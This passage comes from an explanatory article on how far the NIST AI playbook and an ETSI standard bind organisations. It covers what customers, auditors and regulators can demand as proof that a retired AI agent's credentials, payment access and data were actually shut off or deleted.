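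### Who can require proof

NIST describes the suggestions in its playbook as voluntary and the playbook as "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety". An organization can therefore fail an audit against the playbook only if a contract or company policy makes it binding. NIST is also revising the underlying framework.

ETSI's standard uses firmer language, with "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it, but even after adoption it becomes binding mainly through contracts or laws that refer to it. Wired-Gov reported in January that the UK government planned to align its voluntary code of practice with the standard. At that time, ETSI was still developing the method for assessing whether an organisation complies.

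A customer who wants proof of retirement should therefore ask for more than compliance with the ETSI standard, because an auditor who checked only Principle 13 could approve a retirement that left a payment key active. The contract could also require a test showing that every service the agent used now rejects its credentials, and monitoring through one full cycle of the agent's least frequent job.

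The invoice company's financial auditor can ask which accounts could make payments and when each one stopped. A data protection authority can demand evidence that the company deleted personal data.

Auditing providers is harder for the company. ETSI requires operators to carry out due diligence on outside providers and recommends cloud contracts that support compliance, but a small customer has little power to change a large provider's terms. The company can ask OpenAI to confirm in writing that it has deleted the training file, and attach the reply to the record. It cannot check that confirmation itself unless the contract allows an inspection.
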